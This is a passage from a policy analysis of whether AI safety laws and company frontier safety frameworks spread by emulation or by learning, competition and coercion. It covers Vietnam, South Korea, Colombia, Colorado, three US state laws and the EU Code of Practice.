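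An experiment on understanding would be easier than one on motive. Berkowitz and colleagues cautiously suggest that countries invest in legal information and training before they adopt a foreign law. A government with many regional enforcement offices could test a version of this by randomly giving each office training in the rule, extra inspectors, both or neither. All the offices would apply the same law, adopted for the same reasons. If training alone improved enforcement, that would strongly support the third premise, and governments would have a fairly cheap remedy for a rule they had copied without understanding it. If only the extra inspectors helped, lack of understanding was not the main obstacle.

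## National AI laws built on risk tiers

South Korea, Vietnam, Brazil, Colombia and the US state of Colorado have passed or proposed AI laws that resemble the EU AI Act. These laws are the most direct evidence so far on the argument's first premise, that AI safety rules spread mainly by emulation. They provide much less evidence about implementation, because only two of the five are in force and both are less than a year old.

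| Place | Status in late 2026 | What resembles the EU act | What differs | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026, with fines suspended until at least January 2027 | Extra duties for "high-impact" systems; labels on AI-generated content | No compulsory outside audit, no outright bans, low fines | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | Risk tiers; assessment of high-risk systems before use | The prime minister lists the high-risk systems; deployers pay damages first | Ministry of Science and Technology |
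| Brazil | Passed by the Senate in 2024; vote in the lower house postponed in July 2026 | Risk tiers | More emphasis on fundamental rights | A national AI governance system, proposed in a separate bill |
| Colombia | Bill before the House of Representatives | Risk tiers, impact assessments, human oversight | A ministry sets and updates the list of high-risk uses | Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation |
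| Colorado | 2024 act repealed in May 2026; replacement starts in January 2027 | High-risk category and yearly impact assessments, both now repealed | The replacement relies on notices, documentation and human review | State attorney general |

### Adoption before results

None of the five could have learned from the results of the EU's high-risk duties, which start in December 2027. Brazil's bill dates from 2023, when the EU was still negotiating its act. Colorado's governor signed the state's law in May 2024, before the EU act entered into force. South Korea's parliament passed its law that December, before the EU's bans applied. By the time Vietnam's National Assembly voted in December 2025, the bans and the duties on general-purpose models had begun, but no one could learn from either whether a conformity assessment makes hiring software safer. Colombia's bill reached Congress in mid-2026,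 as the EU was postponing the high-risk duties by 16 months.

Only design learning remained possible. After the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, lawmakers copying the high-risk duties could also see that these duties were hard to prepare for and that their own versions would need a way to work without finished standards. This is evidence about a rule's cost and difficulty, but not about whether it prevents harm. Only Vietnam and Colombia acted late enough to use this evidence.

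### Vietnam

Vietnam's law is the closest copy of the EU act now in force. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia traces many of the law's concepts to that act in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts systems into high, medium and low risk and separately prohibits some uses, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people to cause harm. Providers classify their own systems and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before launching a medium- or high-risk one. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before use. Its provider must also manage risks and data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can intervene.

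Both laws also define an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Both could have drawn on the OECD's definition, which Almada notes was incorporated into the EU act, but the OECD words this part slightly differently, so the EU text is more likely to be the model. Alternatively, the translator who put the Vietnamese law into English may have borrowed the EU's phrase.

Vietnam's drafters still changed a good deal. The prime minister decides which systems are high-risk, and the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins says only systems on the official list face the strictest duties. The government listed 46 in mid-2026, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026). A company can check a list far more easily than it can judge whether its system might cause "significant damage", and New York's hiring law shows the risk of letting companies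 decide for themselves whether a law covers them. The list also gives the government a lot of discretion, since removing a system from it would end most of the duties that apply to that system.

Other changes suit a country that imports much of its AI. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a legal contact in Vietnam, and a commercial presence or authorised representative there if the system needs outside certification. Start-ups and small firms can get free sample documents and training, and help with assessment costs. The article on high-risk systems omits the EU's duty of accuracy, which depends heavily on the missing technical standards. This could be an oversight or a sensible choice.

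These changes are good evidence that Vietnamese officials studied the EU's design, but poor evidence of why Vietnam wanted such a law. The law calls for AI to become a "key driver for growth" and encourages mutual recognition of conformity assessments with other countries, which would help Vietnamese exporters. Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam strengthens legal framework to promote AI cooperation and investment* (2026) reports that the science ministry describes its risk-based approach alongside efforts to attract foreign investment in research and infrastructure. Digital Watch's *Vietnam AI Law establishes comprehensive risk based governance framework* finds that the law emphasizes digital sovereignty more than the EU act does. Competition therefore explains the law at least as well as emulation does, although a government seeking investors may also want its country to look well regulated.

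### South Korea

South Korea took less from the EU. In an article for the think tank CEPA, the researcher Anda Bologa argues that the country's AI Basic Act borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency but leaves out its heavy checks before launch. Developers of high-impact systems file a risk review with the science ministry, and outside certification is optional. Officials can demand changes once a system is on the market, or impose fines of up to 30 million won (about €21,000). The EU's maximum fine, for banned practices, is 7% of worldwide turnover, or €70 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion. South Korea also pairs its rules with tax breaks and research funding for its own AI companies.

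South Korea's law leaves out the EU act's best-known features, the bans and the huge fines, which a government that only wanted to look European is unlikely to have done. The omissions fit a government that had read the design and thought parts of it too costly, or one that feared driving developers away. Prestige may also have played a part, though the prestige of having one of the first AI laws is different from that of resembling the EU. The headline of 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), a Korean newspaper's review of the law's first six months, refers to its title of "world's second".

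The act's early trouble comes partly from its departures from the EU text. By late September 2026, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Of these, 212 were about transparency duties and 117 about whether a system counts as high-impact. Companies may label AI-generated content visibly or with an invisible watermark, but the ministry's guidelines require those that choose the watermark to also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Critics object that this leaves little reason to use the watermark.

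A lawyer quoted in the same report would rather make AI model developers responsible for watermarks, since they have the technical means to add them. A bill in the National Assembly would divide the labelling duty between model developers and the businesses that use their models. The EU act and Vietnam's law already divide it in roughly this way, with the provider adding a machine-readable mark and the deployer telling the public about deepfakes. South Korea may end up closer to the EU after finding that its own version caused confusion. A more literal copy of the EU rule might have worked better in this case, although adapting a foreign rule to local conditions usually counts as a sign of understanding.

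The help desk's figures show that some companies are trying to comply and that many are unsure what the law requires, which could equally be true in Europe. They do not measure how many companies comply. The government chose to begin with a period of guidance, so it has not fined anyone yet. That period ends in January 2027, and the country's main employers' federation wants it extended because the detailed criteria are still unsettled (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). Small companies and start-ups also say they are not ready.

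A single year without fines is an ordinary delay, but if the government kept extending the period, the act would start to look symbolic. Because the act's duties already apply, researchers could test now whether companies comply, for example by checking a sample of Korean chatbots and image generators for the required labels.

### Brazil and Colombia

Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill in December 2024, after legislators proposed nearly 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The bill sorts systems by their effect on human life and fundamental rights. Almada describes it as inspired by the EU act but with a stronger focus on those rights. Bologa adds that industry had already succeeded in weakening some of the high-risk provisions.

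The bill's passage through the lower house offers some evidence of design learning. The special committee's work plan (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025) set aside a hearing on the advantages and disadvantages of possible regulatory approaches. The committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research and advocacy group. Hearings can be for show, especially when a bill has already passed one chamber, but a legislature that only wanted an AI law could have passed the Senate's text in early 2025.

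Brazil's Chamber put off its vote on the AI bill until after the 2026 elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) describes an August debate that was still about how the law should treat journalism and copyright. The government has also sent Congress a companion bill to create a national system for regulating AI. Its stated reasons for legislating are legal certainty, innovation and the protection of rights, according to a critical commentary in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026). With the companion bill, Brazil is at least trying to settle who will enforce the AI law before passing it.

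Colombia's Bill 025 of 2026 has drawn the most direct accusation of emulation. *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act* (Arias Rivera, 2026) calls it "regulatory mimicry". The bill would require risk and impact assessments, transparency, human oversight and monitoring for systems that could significantly affect fundamental rights. Arias Rivera accepts these aims but argues that the EU can enforce such duties because it has national authorities, technical experts, money and a market of hundreds of millions of people. Colombia cannot copy the EU's institutions along with the duties, and the bill does not make clear who would do much of the work or with what resources.

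His strongest point is about who controls the technology. A Colombian lender that uses a foreign company's model to screen loan applicants, for example, can keep records of each decision, have staff review refusals, and test whether the model rejects more women than men with the same income. But the lender cannot describe the training data, explain how the developer tested the model, or fix a fault inside it. The EU act assigns most of those tasks to the provider. If Colombia could not in practice enforce its law against foreign providers, local companies would be left with duties they could not meet, while the developers of the most powerful systems carried on as before.

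Arias Rivera also objects that the science ministry, part of the executive, could set and update the list of high-risk uses, which determines who has to comply.

The bill's sponsors, from the left-wing Historic Pact, say it would make AI development ethical and responsible, which does not answer the criticism. A better defence is that the bill would require the ministry to consult the public and give reasons before changing the list. It would also leave final measures against a system to authorities that already have the legal power to take them, so Colombia would not need to build a complete new regulator. Letting an executive body update the list is not unusual either, since the European Commission can amend the EU's list unless the Parliament or the member states object.

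The access problem also has partial solutions. The law could limit a deployer's duties to things it controls, such as records, staff review and tests of the system's output. It could also require foreign providers to supply documentation, much as Vietnam requires some of them to have a local representative. A developer might leave a market of Colombia's size rather than write special paperwork for it. But if it has to write such documents for European customers from December 2027 anyway, sending them to Colombia too would take little extra work. In that respect, a country with little bargaining power gains from copying the EU closely.

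Vietnam's law makes the access problem worse by requiring the deployer to compensate the victim when a high-risk system causes damage, even if everyone has followed the rules. The deployer can then ask the provider or developer for the money back, but only if they have an agreement that allows it. A small clinic that buys diagnostic software from a multinational may have little chance of negotiating one. The rule helps injured patients because they don't have to pursue a foreign company, but it puts the cost on the clinic, which understands the software less than the provider or developer does.

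Arias Rivera forecasts how the bill would be implemented, so his argument bears mainly on the third premise and gives little evidence of why the sponsors wanted the bill. He notes that the party introduced it shortly before leaving office, after failing to treat the issue as urgent during four years in government. The party may have wanted to be seen to have acted, which is closer to symbolic politics than to learning, or a ministry may have taken a long time to finish a draft. The bill may never pass, because the party no longer holds the presidency.

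### The EU's own readiness

Contrasting a capable EU with an unprepared Colombia somewhat exaggerates the difference. Many EU member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the EU's AI Act, which is partly why the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems.

National authorities, not the Commission, will supervise most high-risk systems. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and argues that differences in enforcement now test the EU's single market more than differences in national rules do. A hiring tool could face a well-staffed inspectorate in one country and a single official in another under the same law. Ireland's role in enforcing the GDPR shows how much can depend on one small authority.

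Norway, which is outside the EU but belongs to its single market, is further behind. Its government planned to have an AI law in force by late summer 2026 and now hopes to present a bill in spring 2027, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). The delay depends partly on negotiations with the EU over how the act will apply. Norway has capable officials and plenty of money, so a government that copies an AI law late or without setting up a regulator may still understand the law.

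### Colorado's retreat

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive AI law of any US state. Almada reports that American lawyers describe it as influenced by the EU. The act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to assess the impact of their systems every year. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler), then repealed the act weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

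*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the state's original law on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

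The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. From January 2027, developers must tell deployers what a tool is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and what its known limitations are. Arias Rivera fears Colombian deployers will lack this information. Deployers must tell people that they are using such a tool, explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and let the person affected correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The law drops the earlier act's duty of care and yearly impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem if a fix is possible. Even this version could start late, because a legal challenge by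 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was pending in May (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

Colorado may have learned from the old act's design, but not from its results, because there were none. Two years of argument, including the failed amendments mentioned in The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), gave legislators time to find out which duties companies thought unworkable and why. The replacement is also more than a concession, because a legislature that only wanted to end the dispute could have repealed the act without replacing it.

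Outside pressure explains the timing better. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) reports that observers saw the change as a response to industry complaints and to a federal executive order that threatened to withhold some funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. The funding threat counts as coercion, and any fear that AI companies would leave the state would count as competition.

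Lobbying is harder to classify because it can work through any of the mechanisms. A senator learns something if a company shows that a yearly assessment would cost more than the product earns and the senator changes position as a result. A company that threatens to move its offices to Texas is relying on competition. Lobbyists commonly do both in the same meeting. Colorado's retreat was therefore probably a mixture of coercion, competition and some design learning, with little sign of emulation, since the new law moved away from the EU's model.

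### Japan and the number of imitators

Japan knew the EU model well but passed a different kind of AI law in May 2025. The law promotes research and use, asks companies to cooperate with the government, and imposes no penalties. Almada describes both the Japanese bill and South Korea's law as focused on innovation and without the EU's stricter requirements. According to Bologa, Japan lets companies release a product and monitor it afterwards, while the EU makes them pay for assessment and documentation first.

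If the EU's example helped persuade Japan to avoid compulsory assessments, that is diffusion too. But Japan had no more evidence about the results of the EU's duties than Vietnam did, so if Vietnam acted without evidence, Japan did too. Japan may have judged from the design of the duties that they would cost too much, or wanted to attract developers, or kept to its usual preference for voluntary guidance.

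Bologa argues that the EU act has very few imitators. She found similar frameworks being drafted only in Canada and Brazil, and two laws in Peru that analysts doubt the government can enforce. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland have preferred lighter or more specialised rules. She attributes the small number of imitators to the act's complexity, its high initial costs and the EU's decision to legislate before international talks had produced a common approach. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok adds that many governments now want their own AI models and companies, which makes foreign rules less attractive than they were for privacy.

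Others see more influence. Greenleaf names Chile as a country whose legislators are emulating the act, and Vietnam has passed its law since Bologa wrote. The act may influence companies even more widely. Research reported in Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) found that nearly half of the companies that cite the act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it. But citing the act takes little effort, and a company may do so because it has changed its products or because its rivals cite it.

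Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Among the places discussed here, only Vietnam has a law in force that sorts systems into tiers and requires an assessment of high-risk ones before use. Counting any risk-based AI law adds South Korea and Peru, and counting bills adds Brazil, Colombia and Chile. Schrepel finds that more than half of the national AI laws and bills on his map apply the EU act. Member states are legally obliged to give the act effect, so these laws are not imitations, and a simple count of countries with AI laws could greatly exaggerate how far the model has spread.

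### The first premise so far

The five cases do not support the claim that AI laws spread mainly by emulation. Vietnam and South Korea show design learning, and Brazil probably does too. The first two also had economic reasons to legislate as they did. Colombia's bill is the best candidate for emulation, but the evidence comes from an opponent who was writing mostly about something else. The reasons for Colorado's original act are unclear.

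This could still be emulation, since Vietnam's officials may have wanted a European-style law for their country's reputation and then adapted it carefully. Interviews with the people who chose the EU text over the alternatives would reveal more than official statements about growth and innovation.

The small number of imitators is some evidence against strong pressure to conform. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at about a third of potential adopters, which would be 64 of the UN's 193 members. Far fewer countries have laws like the EU's, and rich democracies with close ties to the EU have felt free to do without one. A government without a risk-tiered AI law does not look improper, so any emulation probably comes from admiration for the EU. That could change if many more countries adopt such laws.

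It is too early to call any of these laws hollow. Colorado's replacement law has not taken effect, Brazil and Colombia have only bills, and South Korea has yet to impose a fine. Vietnam will probably provide the first real test. Most AI systems already in use there must comply by March 2027, and those in health care, education and finance by September 2027. The EU's high-risk duties begin in December 2027 and exempt most systems already on the market. A government that drafts an AI law in 2028 may therefore be able to study how the rules worked in Vietnamese hospitals and banks before comparable results are available from Europe.

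## Frontier-model commitments by companies and US states

Frontier safety frameworks, in which AI developers promise to test their most capable models and act on the results, have a longer record than any risk-tiered AI law. Twelve companies have published one since September 2023, three US states have made them compulsory for the largest developers, and the EU has built them into its AI Act. Researchers have scored what the frameworks contain and, less directly, what companies do, so there is some evidence on whether implementation is hollow as well as on motives.

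### From one company to twelve

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Neither could have known whether such a policy prevents disasters, but both employed researchers who could judge its design, and neither simply copied Anthropic's text. In the versions METR compared in December 2025, for instance, Google DeepMind's policy covers models that manipulate people, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's do not.

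At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to follow this practice, and the number later rose to twenty. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline. These later adopters look more like emulators than the first three do. They promised a framework before writing it, alongside their rivals and in front of governments, when nobody had shown that frameworks make models safer. But a company might also have signed to head off a law, which would be self-interest rather than emulation.

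Eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework for severe risks by late 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six with no framework: Zhipu AI, 01.AI and Minimax in China, Mistral AI in France, Inflection AI in the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. GovAI still counted twelve signatories with frameworks in 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, never signed.

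Signing a pledge takes almost no effort, so emulators might well sign and then do no more. Emulation would fit what the three Chinese companies did, but so would other explanations. The companies answer mainly to a government that has its own AI rules, and no Chinese rival had published a framework for them to match. Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, which is a simpler explanation for why it didn't finish a policy on frontier models.

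METR has also written two example frameworks for companies to consult, one of them for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, and it offers to help companies with their own. It calls the examples illustrative and does not recommend them. A template makes a policy easier to write. A small company can learn a good deal from one, but a company can also use it to produce the expected headings without much thought. In either case, two frameworks may be similar because both companies consulted METR, so the similarity is poor evidence that one copied the other.

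### What the frameworks contain

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company between 0% and 100% on each criterion, based on how fully and firmly its framework addressed it. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may".

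Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve companies had on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | What it covers | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, unknown risks, and how each could lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
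| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse, and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks them, and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

The gap between the median score of 18% and the combined score of 54% means that companies have not adopted one another's best provisions. If all twelve had published the same document, the two scores would be equal. But if five companies each adopted two of ten good provisions, with no overlap, each would score 20% and their combined score would be 100%, even though none had copied another. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that companies copied the form of a framework without its substance.

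A comparison with METR's count is better evidence of form without substance, because it suggests that many companies have a section on accountability that commits them to very little. METR found that all twelve frameworks address accountability, which it defines broadly enough to include an intention to set up oversight. But Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve 0% for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also 0%.

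The low scores have at least three other explanations. One is that methods for analyzing AI risk are immature. Nobody yet knows how to measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, and even the best provisions on risk analysis add up to only 39%. Immaturity cannot explain the governance scores, because banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and auditors for decades.

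Cost is another possible explanation. A risk officer's salary is trivial for Google or Meta, whose governance scores were 12% and 15%, but an officer with real authority might delay a product. A detailed promise can also be used against the company in court. The third explanation, competition, makes both problems worse, since a delay matters more when a rival is about to release something similar.

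Some companies may also have decided that parts of the standard framework do not apply to them. Cohere's policy openly rejects several risks that other companies track, including models that copy themselves, because it considers the research on them immature. A company that only wanted to look like Anthropic would probably not have publicized this difference.

The companies that build the most advanced models do not always make the strongest promises. Companies outside the leading five had the best provision on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, from Abu Dhabi, came third overall with 24%, but SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped write G42's framework.

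None of this suggests that the largest developers lack understanding, which the second premise of the argument about AI rules would lead us to expect. Their researchers helped to invent the tests that the frameworks describe, and Google could easily copy G42's commitment to yearly outside audits. These developers have more probably chosen not to bind themselves. A lack of understanding is more plausible among smaller companies that started from a template.

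### Weaker promises and clauses about rivals

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both weakened some commitments. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" show such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a model that speeds up AI research to about twice its 2020–2024 rate. In the next version of its framework, it referred to a substantial increase over "historical rates", which leaves the company to decide what counts.

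Neither company published a clear reason for the changes. They may have learned that the original promises were badly designed, or they may just have found them inconvenient, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Anthropic did explain its largest change. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, removed the commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them from version 3.0 onwards. By 2026 Anthropic had worked under its own rules for more than two years, far more experience than any company had when it first wrote a framework, so the revision could reflect learning. But it also removed a promise that could have badly hurt the company if its rivals did not pause too.

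The revision is a test of whether other companies were following Anthropic. In December 2025, METR counted eight frameworks that set conditions for halting development. If companies adopted those conditions to resemble Anthropic, some should now drop them without giving reasons of their own. If they adopted them because they thought they would work, they should keep them unless they find Anthropic's reasoning persuasive.

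Several frameworks refer explicitly to competitors. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta's model might not reach it if another company's model is equally dangerous. Before the 2026 revision, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

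Such clauses make competition an explicit part of a company's commitments. A reasonable argument for them is that a careful company that stops while a careless one continues may lose its influence without making anyone safer. The danger is that each company can use another's conduct to justify taking more risk. Suppose that companies take turns accepting 10% more risk than their riskiest rival. After ten turns, the accepted risk is about 2.6 times its original level, although no company ever went more than 10% beyond a competitor.

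A promise that binds all developers would avoid this. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). A law can do the same for every developer it covers.

### California, New York and Illinois

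California's first attempt at such a law, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have made developers liable for some severe harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, which he rewrote around their advice. Wiener's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the experts' approach as "trust, but verify". Under this approach, developers design and publish their own safety practices, and the state checks whether they follow them.

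California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn companies' voluntary commitments into ones the public can hold them to.

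Lobbying also shaped the final text. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened it under pressure from the technology industry. In a later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell adds that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December 2025, only after legislators agreed to rewrite most of it to resemble SB 53.

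| | New York's bill as passed, June 2025 | California's SB 53, September 2025 | New York's law after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations in training, at a computing cost above $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train such models | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
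| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Who applies it | Attorney general | Attorney general; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

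SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Both set their training compute threshold at ten times the level above which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk.

Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that KPMG (2026) describes as based on the other two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law adds a yearly independent audit of large developers, which neither of the other states requires. Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, give monthly updates to the employee who raised a concern, and brief directors every quarter. New York's law has no protection for whistleblowers.

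Under the five tests for telling mechanisms apart, it is fairly clear that neither New York nor Illinois could have learned much from the results of California's SB 53. New York agreed to its rewrite before SB 53 had taken effect, and Illinois acted after the law had been in effect for about half a year. But all three states could see more than two years of voluntary frameworks, including where promises were vague or missing. A legislator who concluded from these that companies needed a legal duty was learning from experience, though with a different rule.

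Asking whether states copy success or prestige is little help here, because California has no results yet and most of the companies concerned are based there. Shared wording is more informative, since New York replaced its own definitions with California's. But the influence did not all run one way. In July 2025, before any of these bills had become law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Michigan bill shared several important features. Legislators were drawing on the same ideas, many of which came from the companies' own frameworks.

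Adaptation is easiest to see in Illinois. Its law invokes a particular clause of the state's constitution to bar cities from regulating AI, and its audit requirement is the most demanding new duty in any of the three laws. A state that only wanted a law like California's had no reason to add an audit. New York kept its own shorter deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers, which also suggests that its drafters considered how the law would work.

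The public record suggests mixed motives. Hochul presented the rewritten law as a common benchmark for the country's leading technology states, which is both a practical argument for uniform duties and an appeal to status. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom had called his law a blueprint for other states. Developers wanted to avoid fifty different sets of rules, and the federal government was threatening to challenge state AI laws in court. Matching a law the industry had already accepted was safer than defending a stricter one. Competition and federal pressure therefore explain New York's rewrite at least as well as emulation does, while Illinois's law mostly reflects design learning.

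More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a specific promise carries a legal risk that a vague one does not. A company advised by cautious lawyers might reasonably replace "will" with "may" in its framework. The statute requires a framework to cover certain subjects, such as how the developer assesses thresholds, but leaves most of the content to the developer.

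### How the EU made frameworks a way to comply

The EU reached a similar result through a different process. The AI Act gives little detail on how providers of models with systemic risk should meet their duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides that detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

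Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must meet the act's duties whether or not they sign. A provider that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the act. One that does not sign must show this another way, which is likely to take more work and leave it less sure of the result. When the code appeared, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

The framework that signatories must give the EU's AI Office under that chapter closely resembles the ones companies had been publishing since 2023. For example, it must divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted similar capability thresholds, so European officials were now borrowing from American companies.

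The AI Office might accept a framework merely because it has the right sections, much as American courts accepted employers' anti-discrimination policies as signs of compliance. But the code asks for more than most companies had offered. Only nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison had capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

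Legal duties have also changed why companies write frameworks. A provider that adopts one to satisfy the AI Office is responding to a threat of fines, which is coercion, whatever its motive was in 2023. Some companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, now keep a compliance framework separate from their voluntary policy. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored its older, voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. A company with two documents can make its bolder promises in the one that regulators are less likely to enforce.

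### Whether companies keep their promises

A company's safety framework can promise more or less than the company does in practice. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, although xAI's framework promised to share such results. Anthropic described open-ended searches for unknown dangers in research from 2022, but its framework received almost no credit for them because the framework did not commit the company to continue them.

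The most thorough study of whether companies keep their commitments covers an earlier set. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and marking AI-generated images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them using public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two researchers answered every question separately, agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

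The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Companies that signed earlier did better.

| When the companies signed | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

This looks like the pattern among American hospitals, where early adopters adapted quality management to their needs and later ones adopted it for legitimacy. But the first group differed from the others in more than when it signed. Six of the seven, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, are large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that advises its members on safety frameworks. These six averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, signed on the same day but later lost most of its staff, and it scored 36.7%, below the second group's average.

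Some of the promises were also less relevant to companies in the second group. Palantir and Salesforce mainly build products on AI models, so a commitment to protect unreleased models from theft matters less for them than for OpenAI. Apple signed only five months before the study ended. The White House approached companies in stages, so the signing date may reflect which companies officials thought most important more than any company's motive. Wang and colleagues suggest that the promises suited the first group's existing business better.

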